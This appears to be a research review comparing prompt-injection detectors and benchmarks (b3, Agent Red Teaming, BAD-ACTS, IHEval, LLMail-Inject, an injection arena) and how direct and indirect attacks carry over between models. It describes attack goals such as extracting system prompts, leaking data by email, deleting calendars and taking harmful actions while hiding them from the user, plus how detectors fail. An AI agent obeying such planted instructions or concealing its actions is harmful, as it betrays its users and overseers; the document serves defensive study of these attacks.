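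One detector also has documented game data in its training set. ProtectAI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* lists twelve public training datasets, including a Gandalf set and the HackAPrompt data, and reports that this first version caught 99.97% of the attacks in the company's own evaluation. The card for its successor, ProtectAI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, adds a harder test on 20,000 prompts from datasets that the company had not used for training, where the first version caught 99.6% of the attacks. In Liu's tests, the same detector caught 0.7% of the injections in AgentDojo, 23.3% in τ-bench and 0.4% in BIPIA.

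Part of this drop comes from the choice of threshold. The accuracy and precision on the newer card imply that the first version flagged about 10% of harmless prompts in the company's test, whereas Liu allowed 1%. But random scores would also catch 1% of attacks at Liu's setting, so the detector did no better than chance on two of the three benchmarks. The 20,000 prompts also show that a detector can pass a test on held-out datasets and still fail on tool outputs, if the held-out prompts resemble the old ones.

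This example shows that a detector trained partly on real game attacks can score almost perfectly on typed prompts and still be nearly useless on an agent's records. It does not show that the game data caused the poor result, because Protect AI mixed that data with many other prompts and nobody trained an otherwise identical detector without it. The detector's successor, which Protect AI trained on a new dataset, did no better.

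### False alarms on harmless records

False alarms carried over much better than detection. The detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.67. A developer who measures a detector's false alarms on one agent's tool outputs can therefore learn something about its false alarms with another agent.

Tests on ordinary prose gave little indication of how often a detector would flag harmless tool outputs. Protect AI's second detector flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. By that measure, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. A typical example is the harmless password confirmation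 to which another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score.

Markup seems to cause some of these alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, this simple change raised detection only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

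Game data could not have revealed any of this, because a password game has no calendars, bookings or customer records. If a developer already has a detector trained on game attacks, harmless tool outputs may be more useful than more attacks. They are easy to collect by running the agent on ordinary tasks.

### Detectors that did well on both agent benchmarks

Horizon-Labs did well on both benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. Its developers had trained it on planted instructions in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five public datasets that supplied these examples and found no attacks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA. Wolf Defender, second best on AgentDojo and third on τ-bench, is harder to assess because its training data is not public. Its developers also report results on a test built from AgentDojo's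 attacks, so they may have had AgentDojo in mind when they designed the detector.

These two results suggest that a detector can generalise from one agent to another if its training data has the right form. But Liu's explanation does not fit every result, because a detector trained on typed attacks can evidently still be useful on tool outputs. Neither version of Prompt Guard 2 was trained on agent data, as far as its documentation shows, yet both caught between 58% and 70% of the injections on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. That is far better than most of the older detectors, though well below the 97.5% at 1% false positives that Meta reported on a private dataset, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

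The wording of the hidden attacks may explain some of this. Liu notes that AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model and look much like typed injections, while the instructions in τ-bench and BIPIA do not. Prismor, a detector trained on two collections of prompts, caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo, 15.2% in τ-bench and 4.0% in BIPIA. So a detector trained on game attacks might catch hidden injections that resemble typed ones and miss those that look like ordinary requests. But Protect AI's first detector doesn't fit this pattern, because it failed on AgentDojo too.

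Liu also tested two general language models that received the user's request along with the tool output. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks. Knowing what the user wanted therefore helped, but not enough to match the best specialised detectors. On BIPIA the two models caught only 15% and 8%. Almost every detector did worst on instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other detector or model caught more than 39%. These are probably much the same instructions that Biswas excluded because a detector may be right to ignore them, so the low scores partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as an attack.

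All of these tests used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the detector would probably evade it more often than these results show. The tool outputs came from simulations, and real web pages and company databases are messier. Liu also chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and the best detectors for attacks in a product review might differ from the best for attacks in a product name.

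Liu tested no commercial detectors, so the results don't cover Lakera Guard, the product most closely tied to a password game. Li and Liu tested it in 2024. It correctly classified 88% of their harmless sentences with trigger words, about as many as PIGuard, but caught only 53% of the attacks in a mixture of PINT and BIPIA, compared with 77% for PIGuard. PIGuard had an advantage because it was trained on BIPIA, and Lakera has had two years to improve its product since then. These studies don't show how the current version of Lakera Guard performs on an agent's tool outputs.

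## Do models that resist direct attacks also resist indirect ones?

The ranking of Liu's detectors often changed from one benchmark to the next. The language models that run agents might rank more consistently, since the same model handles both typed and planted text.

Results from typed attacks can carry over to planted ones in two ways. The **level** carries over if both kinds of attack succeed about equally often, and the **rank** carries over if the models come out in the same order. Suppose that typed attacks succeed against three models 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and planted attacks succeed 25%, 40% and 60% of the time. The rank carries over but the level does not. A company could use the typed-attack results to choose between the three models, but an insurer who used them to estimate losses would underestimate how often planted attacks succeed.

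Four studies from 2025 tried both direct and indirect attacks on the same models. Their results differ on which kind succeeds more often, and they give only moderate support to the idea that models rank in the same order of resistance to both.

### b3, a benchmark with both kinds of attack

Bazinska and colleagues, at Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute, built the b3 ("backbone breaker") benchmark from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, the successor to the original password game. Players type some attacks into a chat window and plant others in a web page, a file or a similar source. In a trial with 947 players, the game randomly assigned each player to one of seven models. It scored every attempt from 0 to 100, and players needed a score above 75 to advance. They wrote 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75.

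Testing a whole agent is slow, and a failure may come from ordinary software rather than the model, so b3 uses **threat snapshots**, each of which captures the moment when an attacker's text reaches the model. This is possible because the model's context at each step contains everything it needs for the next one. A snapshot specifies the context, where the attack is inserted in it, and a rule for scoring the model's output. The score runs from 0, if the attack achieved nothing, to 1, if it fully achieved its goal. Bazinska and colleagues note that a snapshot cannot measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document.

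The ten applications consist of four with direct attacks and six with indirect ones.

| Application | Where the attack enters | Attacker's goal | Task type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cycling coach | Chat | Reveal the system prompt | Direct context extraction |
| Shopping assistant | Chat | Reveal confidential tools | Direct context extraction |
| Mental health chatbot | Chat | Produce foul language | Direct instruction override |
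| Company messenger | Chat | Send an email in the chief executive's name | Direct tool invocation |
| Travel planner | Web page | Add a phishing link to an itinerary | Indirect instruction override |
| Investment adviser | Uploaded PDF | Recommend a bad investment | Indirect instruction override |
| Code reviewer | Rules file | Propose malicious code | Indirect instruction override |
| Desktop assistant | Tool description | Leak the chat history | Indirect tool invocation |
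| Legal assistant | Court filing | Email out protected witness data | Indirect tool invocation |
| Assistant with a memory | Memory entry | Talk only about Winnie the Pooh | Denial of AI service |

The six task types combine the attack's route with the part of the output it affects. An instruction override changes what the model writes, and a tool invocation makes it call a tool. Context extraction and denial of service can affect either the text or the tool calls. The cycling coach is the closest of the ten to a password game, because the attacker wants the model to reveal something in its instructions.

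Each application has three versions, for a total of 30 snapshots. The first has a simple system prompt. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless text around the attack. The third uses the simple version, then calls the same model again to judge the output. The score becomes zero if the judge finds a violation, according to Inspect Evals' *b3*, the documentation for the public code.

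Bazinska and colleagues selected 21 attacks per application and ran each one five times on all three versions. That gives 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 scored runs per model, of which 1,260 are direct and 1,890 indirect. A model's vulnerability score is the average result, where lower is better. For a model m and a set of snapshots T,

V(m, T) = (1/|T|) Σ<sub>(i, ℓ) in T</sub> (1/|A<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>a in A<sub>i</sub></sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub>

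Here i is the application, ℓ is the version, A<sub>i</sub> is the set of attacks on that application, and s<sub>k</sub> is the score on the k-th of N repeats.

Since 12 of the 30 snapshots are direct, the total score is 0.4 times the direct score plus 0.6 times the indirect score. Models with the same total can therefore differ in ways that matter to a developer. A hypothetical model with a direct score of 0.20 and an indirect score of 0.40 has a total of 0.32, and so does one with a direct score of 0.44 and an indirect score of 0.24. The second model is the better choice for an agent that reads strangers' emails on behalf of trusted employees.

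### How far b3's ranking holds

Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, all released by late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first overall and in all three versions. They report that models rank in roughly the same order across broad groups of snapshots, including direct and indirect ones, but that the order varies more between the six task types.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use direct attacks to choose a model, but the evidence is limited. The paper plots direct and indirect scores only for the models that came first or last in at least one group, and it does not report a correlation between the two scores. The same models could come first and last in both groups even if many of the models in between ranked differently.

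The differences between task types are also hard to interpret. Three of the six types contain only one application each, so an apparent effect of the task type could be an effect of the application. For example, the mental health chatbot is the only test of direct instruction override, so a model that resists most direct attacks but swears easily would do badly on that type.

The direct and indirect levels are even harder to compare because their scoring rules differ. The cycling coach's score depends on how much of the system prompt appears in the output, and an output with 55% of the prompt scores 0.5. The investment adviser's score depends only on the recommendation field, so it is nearly all or nothing. An average of 0.3 could mean that many attacks extracted part of the coach's prompt or that 30% of attacks changed the adviser's recommendation.

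Scores depend heavily on which attacks are used. To pick the benchmark's attacks, Bazinska and colleagues resubmitted every successful attack to the seven models in the game, averaged the results, and kept the seven strongest for each version of each application. These 210 attacks score 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the attacks they released publicly. A developer who tests a model on the public set should therefore expect a much lower score than the published one, even if the model is no more secure.

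Selection affects the ranking less. The ranking did not change when Bazinska and colleagues excluded attacks that players had written against the model being scored. They also created ten new applications with similar entry points but different goals, and had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original on Spearman's rho, another measure on which identical rankings score 1. When they adapted the attacks back to the original applications, the attacks became weaker and the correlation was 0.57. They conclude from this that the quality of the attacks matters more to the ranking than the choice of applications. But they also report that about 10% of random rankings would score above 0.57. With 34 models, almost no random rankings would score that high, so this check probably covered only a handful of the models.

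### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

The largest comparison of levels comes from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

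| Type of violation | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates count successes per user session. The overall rate is 12.7% per session but only about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). A session can include several attempts, so part of the gap between direct and indirect attacks could come from differences in how long people kept trying.

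Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and at least three times as often for each type of violation that included both kinds of attack. A different mix of violations therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. But the scenarios within each type also differed, and some goals were probably harder than others.

In one direct scenario, a medical assistant has an explicit rule against looking up any patient other than the current user, and the attacker has to make it break that rule. In one indirect scenario, a user asks a calendar assistant for local events, and the attacker writes the description of one event to try to make the assistant delete the user's appointments for the year. The assistant's instructions say that it deletes events when users explicitly request it, but contain no rule about instructions in search results. An explicit prohibition may well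 be harder to overcome, whichever route the attack takes. However, some indirect scenarios also have one, such as a recruitment scenario in which the agent is instructed to give the lowest score to any CV that asks for a high one.

Participants also chose which scenarios to spend time on. If skilled attackers preferred indirect scenarios, or people gave up sooner on direct ones, the rates would differ even if the models were equally vulnerable to both. Zou and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it is because it joined the contest late, after attackers had practised.

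Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou and colleagues give examples of entries that satisfied the automated judges without meeting the real criteria, such as output that used a forbidden language but contained no proper sentences. Their examples involve direct attacks, so correcting these errors would lower the direct rate and widen the gap. They do not estimate how common such errors were.

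The contest gives little evidence about whether the models that best resist direct attacks also best resist indirect ones, because the paper reports each rate for all models together. In a follow-up test, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt each, depending on the model, and in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts for most models. This suggests that choosing the model with the lowest single-attempt rate would give a company little protection against an attacker who can try ten times.

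### The same goals by two routes

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) comes closer to changing only the attack's route. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, simulates teams of agents that plan trips, act as a personal assistant, write financial articles, produce code or debate a question. The attacker tries to make the agents carry out actions from a core set of 238 harmful ones, such as sending a particular message or deleting a file, and a program checks the agents' tool calls for the action.

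Nöther and colleagues added a fixed attack to the user's instruction in the direct test and put a similar attack in a tool's output in the indirect test. The debating agents have no tools, so they took part only in the direct test. Leaving them out and weighting the other four teams equally, as the published averages do, makes the comparison fairer.

| Model | Attack in the user's instruction | Attack in a tool's output |
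| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 64% | 59% |
| Mistral Nemo | 58% | 38% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3 | 41% | 38% |
| Command R | 31% | 14% |

Here the direct attacks succeeded more often against every model, the opposite of the result in the Agent Red Teaming challenge. This is probably because a model is supposed to obey its user, so it is more likely to follow a harmful instruction in the user's message unless a rule or its safety training forbids it. The indirect attack was also harder to carry out because only certain agents in each team can use certain tools, so the agent that read the attack often had to pass it on to another agent before it could take effect.

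Whether direct or indirect attacks succeeded more often varied by team and model, which the averages don't show. In the personal assistant team, which handles calendars, web searches and bank transfers, attacks through tool outputs succeeded more often than direct attacks against three of the six models. Attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 47% of the time through the user's instruction and 74% through a tool. In the coding team, direct attacks succeeded more often against all six models. Against Mistral Nemo, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and indirect ones 17%.

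The models ranked partly the same for direct and indirect attacks. Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 are in the same order in both columns, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. About 14% of random orderings would agree at least this well, so six models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Llama 70B accounts for three of the four reversals, because it was the most vulnerable of the six to direct attacks but only the fourth most vulnerable to attacks in tool outputs.

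An advantage of BAD-ACTS is that both attacks are fixed, so people's skill and persistence cannot affect the result. For the same reason, the result may be a poor guide to how models handle a capable attacker. The published rates also imply different numbers of runs in the two tests, so the goals may not match perfectly.

### Models that change places

The clearest reversals come from *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models follow instructions from the system prompt and the user over conflicting ones from less trusted sources. The direct attacks combine Tensor Trust's hijacking and extraction attempts with the benchmark's own system prompts. For the indirect attacks, a simulated tool returns the usernames in a chat channel. The user asks for the shortest name, but the tool output also contains an unrelated question. Each requires a one-word answer, so the model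 cannot answer both, and it scores only if it gives the right username.

| Model (2024) | Hijacking attempts resisted | Extraction attempts resisted | User's task done, planted question | User's task done, no planted question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 97% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 96% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47% | 60% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43% | 29% | 66% | 92% |
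| Qwen2 72B | 37% | 35% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 25% | 14% | 94% |

GPT-4o mini was among the best models at resisting game attacks, but it never completed the user's task when the tool output contained a planted question. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on the game attacks but better than any other model on the tool test. These results are further evidence against Toyer and colleagues' "prerequisite" claim, at least as a rule about individual models.

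Across the 11 models that took both tests, the rankings on hijacking and planted questions have a Kendall's tau of 0.37, leaving out ties. Two of the models scored zero on the tool task even without a planted question, so their failures are not evidence about security. Excluding these two models lowers tau to 0.20.

However, the tool test is an imperfect measure of security. Most of the planted questions are harmless, so a model that answers one may still refuse to send an email for a stranger or delete a file. Even with no planted question, GPT-4o mini was right only 59% of the time. The models are all old, but the example shows that a single model can do well in one setting and fail in the other.

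Readiness to refuse may explain some of these reversals. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, seven model configurations ranked in much the same order on Tensor Trust as on a test of refusing unsafe requests (correlation about 0.86). Refusing is a good response to someone who demands a secret, but when a user's inbox contains an attack, the agent should usually ignore the attack and carry on with the task. *INFUSE* reports that no model refused in more than 1% of runs on its indirect attacks. A strong tendency to refuse could therefore raise a model's rank in a game without helping it much as an agent. Lakera's *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark* similarly reports that several models considered safe still took harmful actions when attacked indirectly, but it gives no numbers.

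An easy test can also hide a difference between models. GPT-5-Mini scored the same on Gandalf before and after the extra training by Guo and colleagues, but the trained version did better on harder tests, including Tensor Trust. Human attackers also succeeded on only 11.7% of tasks against the trained version, down from 36.2% before the training, although they made more attempts per task.

### Why rank can carry over when level does not

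A simple model shows how both results can be true at once. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds, and suppose that the odds of success are the product of the model's weakness w and the ease of attack in that setting, e:

p / (1 − p) = w × e

Moving to a setting that is easier for attackers multiplies the odds of a successful attack by the same factor for every model, which raises all the success rates without changing their order. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, the odds of success were about six times higher for indirect attacks than for direct ones. If that factor applied to each of three models with direct attack success rates of 2%, 6% and 12%, their indirect rates would be about 11%, 28% and 45%.

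The ranking of models changes between direct and indirect attacks when a model has a weakness specific to one of them. Its developer may have trained it mainly to resist planted instructions, as with Meta-SecAlign, or it may be unusually likely to obey text that a tool returns. Models with similar scores could easily swap ranks because of such a weakness. A model that is far more vulnerable than another to one kind of attack will probably remain so for the other.

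Models can differ very consistently in how easily they are misled when the kind of attack stays the same. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results by relevance, using attacks planted in the results. Success rates on general search datasets predicted about 94% of the variation in success rates on specialised ones. The weaker agreement in BAD-ACTS and *IHEval* may come from the switch between direct and indirect attacks, but those comparisons also involve fewer models and, in *IHEval*, very different tasks.

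Success rates vary widely even among tests of indirect attacks. They ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, well below the 27.1% per session in the Agent Red Teaming challenge. In *INFUSE*, the average rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Rankings of models can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2% in *INFUSE* because a cost limit cut its runs short, and the paper warns against treating the figure as a sign of robustness.

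The studies also disagree about what kind of model is more secure, though they tested different models. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be harder to attack and that reasoning before answering usually helped. Zou and colleagues found little relation between capability and robustness, and inconclusive evidence on whether reasoning helps. In BAD-ACTS, where the main test uses a corrupted agent inside a team of agents, more capable models were often easier to manipulate.

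No study has yet isolated the effect of the attack's route. b3 assigned players to models at random, but its direct and indirect applications have different goals and scoring rules, and its attacks are the strongest that players found. The Agent Red Teaming challenge let participants choose what to attack. BAD-ACTS kept the goals similar but used one fixed attack per route. A better experiment would have every attacker try to cause the same harmful action, randomly assign each attacker to type the attack directly or hide it in content the model reads, and allow the same number of attempts against the same models. With a few dozen models, it could measure both how much attack success rates differ between routes and how closely the two rankings of models agree.

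## What changes when an agent retrieves content, acts and takes many steps

Comparisons of models usually begin with the attack already in the model's context. In a working agent, the attack has to get there first, and the model's response may not determine whether it succeeds. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email to a woman whose agent handles her mail. For the attack to succeed, the agent must retrieve the email, any filter must let it through, the model must follow the instruction, and the software must allow the resulting action.

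### Multiplying the stages

The overall probability of success is a product:

P = r × u × f × a

Here r is the probability that the agent retrieves the attack, u is the probability that the filter then misses it, f is the probability that the model follows an attack the filter has missed, and a is the probability that the software allows the action. The table gives made-up values for three agents.

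| Hypothetical agent | Retrieved (r) | Missed by filter (u) | Followed (f) | Allowed (a) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email assistant | 100% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% |
| Web shopper | 5% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 3% |
| Coding agent | 50% | 60% | 10% | 100% | 3% |

An attack is equally likely to succeed against all three agents. But a test that puts the attack directly into the context measures only *f*, and would make the coding agent look six times safer than the web shopper. A detector test measures only *u*, and would make the email assistant look safest. A password game has no retrieval stage, and *a* hardly matters there because the harm is in the reply itself.

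A developer can also intervene at several stages. If the web shopper's owner had to confirm each purchase and refused four out of five fraudulent ones, *a* would fall to 20% and the overall rate to 0.6%, with the same model and no filter.

Multiplying the published rates for each stage gives an attack's overall success rate only if each rate describes the attacks that got through the earlier stages, and published rates seldom do.

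### An email contest scored by stage

*LLMail-Inject* describes a contest, run by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, that recorded how far each attack got. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could send email, and tried to make it send a particular message to a particular address. They could not see the model's output, but they knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt which goals it had met. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, of which 208,095 were distinct.

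The first round had 40 versions of the task, one for each combination of two models (Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini), four levels and five defences. On the first two levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's email. On the other two, the user asked about a topic and the assistant searched the mailbox, so the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. On the last level, the attacker also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

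Three of the defences were detectors: a commercial text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's activations for signs that outside text has changed the model's task. The fourth was spotlighting, and the fifth combined the other four.

The assistant retrieved 362,000 of the about 371,000 emails in this round. The rate was high mostly because two levels guaranteed retrieval and participants knew the search topics on the others. The organisers ran the model on every retrieved email, including those a defence had flagged, so the later stages can be compared.

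| Outcome | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Recipient also correct | 6,100 (3%) | 28,600 (16%) |
| Content also correct | 3,000 (2%) | 21,400 (12%) |

Only the 3,000 emails in the last row that went undetected count as full successes, which is 0.8% of the total.

The stages were far from independent. The defences flagged half of all retrieved emails, but 88% of those that would have worked. About 6.7% of retrieved emails made the assistant send exactly the right message. Multiplying that by the half that went undetected gives about 3.3%, four times the true share that worked undetected.

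The organisers' explanation, that stronger attacks are easier to detect, is plausible but probably incomplete. Some submissions must have been tests or half-finished attempts, which neither trigger the detector nor affect the model. The versions with only spotlighting had no detector, so their emails presumably all counted as undetected, and spotlighting made many of them fail. Whatever the cause, a developer who had measured the detector and the model separately would have misjudged how well they worked together.

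The 0.8% rate also doesn't show how well persistent attackers did. On the last level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually succeeded, as did 53% against spotlighting, 44% against TaskTracker, 32% against the judge and 17% against all four combined. Across the levels, teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, and teams that beat the judge needed 506. These averages leave out teams that gave up. The number of attempts also varied very widely, so a few very persistent teams may have raised the averages a lot.

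In the second round, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. By then the organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's prompt and the system prompt, and added a blocklist of earlier attacks, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. The round was also shorter and drew fewer teams.

After the contest, the organisers replayed recorded attacks on other models. The attacks triggered unauthorised tool calls 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta-SecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. According to the same paper, GPT-5 had failed on at most 0.2% of attacks in earlier agent benchmarks. The replay rates measure only the model's stage, so comparing them with the contest's 0.8% does not show that GPT-5 is the weaker system.

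### Whether the agent gets as far as the attack

Because *LLMail-Inject* fixed most of the retrieval stage in advance, it gives little idea of how often an agent never encounters an attack. Rashidi (2026) measured this directly in a small experiment, reported in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. An agent running GPT-4o-mini worked on 20 office tasks, each designed to need three tool calls. Rashidi placed the attack in the first tool's result, then repeated the tasks with the attack in later positions.

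| Position of the attack | Tasks in which the agent got that far | Successful attacks | Success once reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First tool call | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Success fell from 60% of tasks at the first position to 20% at the second, mainly because the agent usually finished before making a second call. Once it reached the attack, it was nearly as likely to follow it. The zeros in the last two rows mean little, because no task needed a fourth call. With only seven cases each, the second and third rows can't show whether the model becomes more resistant as it goes on. (Rashidi also inferred exposure from the number of calls, which is slightly wrong when an agent calls its tools in an unexpected order.)

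None of the attacks succeeded against an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because the agent often answered without using its tools. A low attack success rate can therefore partly reflect an agent that does less of its job.

Rashidi notes that two-thirds of the successes came from the first position and suggests that checking only the first tool output would stop those attacks. This seems like poor advice, because the experiment tested each position equally often, whereas an attacker who learned that the agent checked only the first output would plant text where a later call would find it.

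The amount of text the agent retrieves may also matter. In *LLMail-Inject*, teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had the least success when the user asked for only two emails, although this looks like the easiest level. The organisers suggest that a longer context may weaken the effect of training the model to rank instructions by their source. However, the attacker's email came last on that level and in the middle on the next, so the effects of length and position are hard to separate.

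### Acting without telling the user

In most scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, an attack counted only if the agent took the intended action and then gave no sign of the attack in its final reply. Gray Swan ran the competition, and CAISI helped develop the analysis, which appeared in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time.

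The organisers scored the action and the reply separately, so readers can see how much the second requirement matters. In the table, the rates of harmful action for the three Claude models are approximate because they come from dividing the overall rate by the share that passed the reply check.

| Model | Agent took the harmful action | Of these, reply also passed | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
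| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.1% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1% | 24% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.5's rate of harmful actions was about four times its overall rate. It was 2.6 times as robust as Haiku 4.5 by the overall rate, but only about 1.5 times as robust by harmful actions alone. Much of its lead came from replies that revealed the attack, which would not help a company that runs the agent overnight with nobody reading its replies.

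The attack success rate also depended on what the agent was doing. It averaged 4.8% for agents using tools such as email, 3.1% for agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. The organisers think the coding scenarios, which came from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% for tool use. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable when operating a computer, with 1.1% of attacks succeeding.

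Although only a small share of attempts succeeded, participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

The organisers call these rates an upper bound because attackers saw more than real ones usually would. They also warn that attackers spread their effort unevenly across models. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation, just before the agent read the attack, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would retrieve it.

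### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. CAISI reported an asymmetry between strong and weak models that these averages don't show. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

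Most of the 2,679 attacks came from weaker models, so even the 2.5% for Opus 4.5 probably reflects the mix of attacks more than the model's security. The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the rerun.

Many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. A single success does not show that an attack works reliably, so success rates will tend to fall when attacks are replayed, even on the same model.

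### Later rounds

Gray Swan has since added attacks from competitions in the first half of 2026 to the benchmark, which now has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they worked on several models. Anthropic gives results on this version in its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

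| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen (4.1% within 15 attempts). Attacks through ordinary tools, the most successful kind in the original competition, never succeeded against Fable 5.1.

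The comparison includes only models that had not been targets in the competitions. Anthropic explains that attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target, so including those models would make them look worse than the rest. This is reasonable, but the comparison therefore measures how well attacks written for other models transfer, and a dedicated attacker would not rely on transfer. A separate safety filter also redirected about 23% of the runs on Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attack success rate was about the same either way.

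Opus 5 had scored better two months earlier, on the previous version of the benchmark. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on that version, compared with 4.8% on the new one. Redirecting some requests may have contributed to the difference, but the new version also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Benchmark scores for agents should therefore be reported with a date, just as scores on game data should.

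Another test in the same report produces a different ranking. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic reports results with and without its "probes", which inspect tool outputs for injections before the model acts on them. All the results below are for models with extended reasoning on.

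| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

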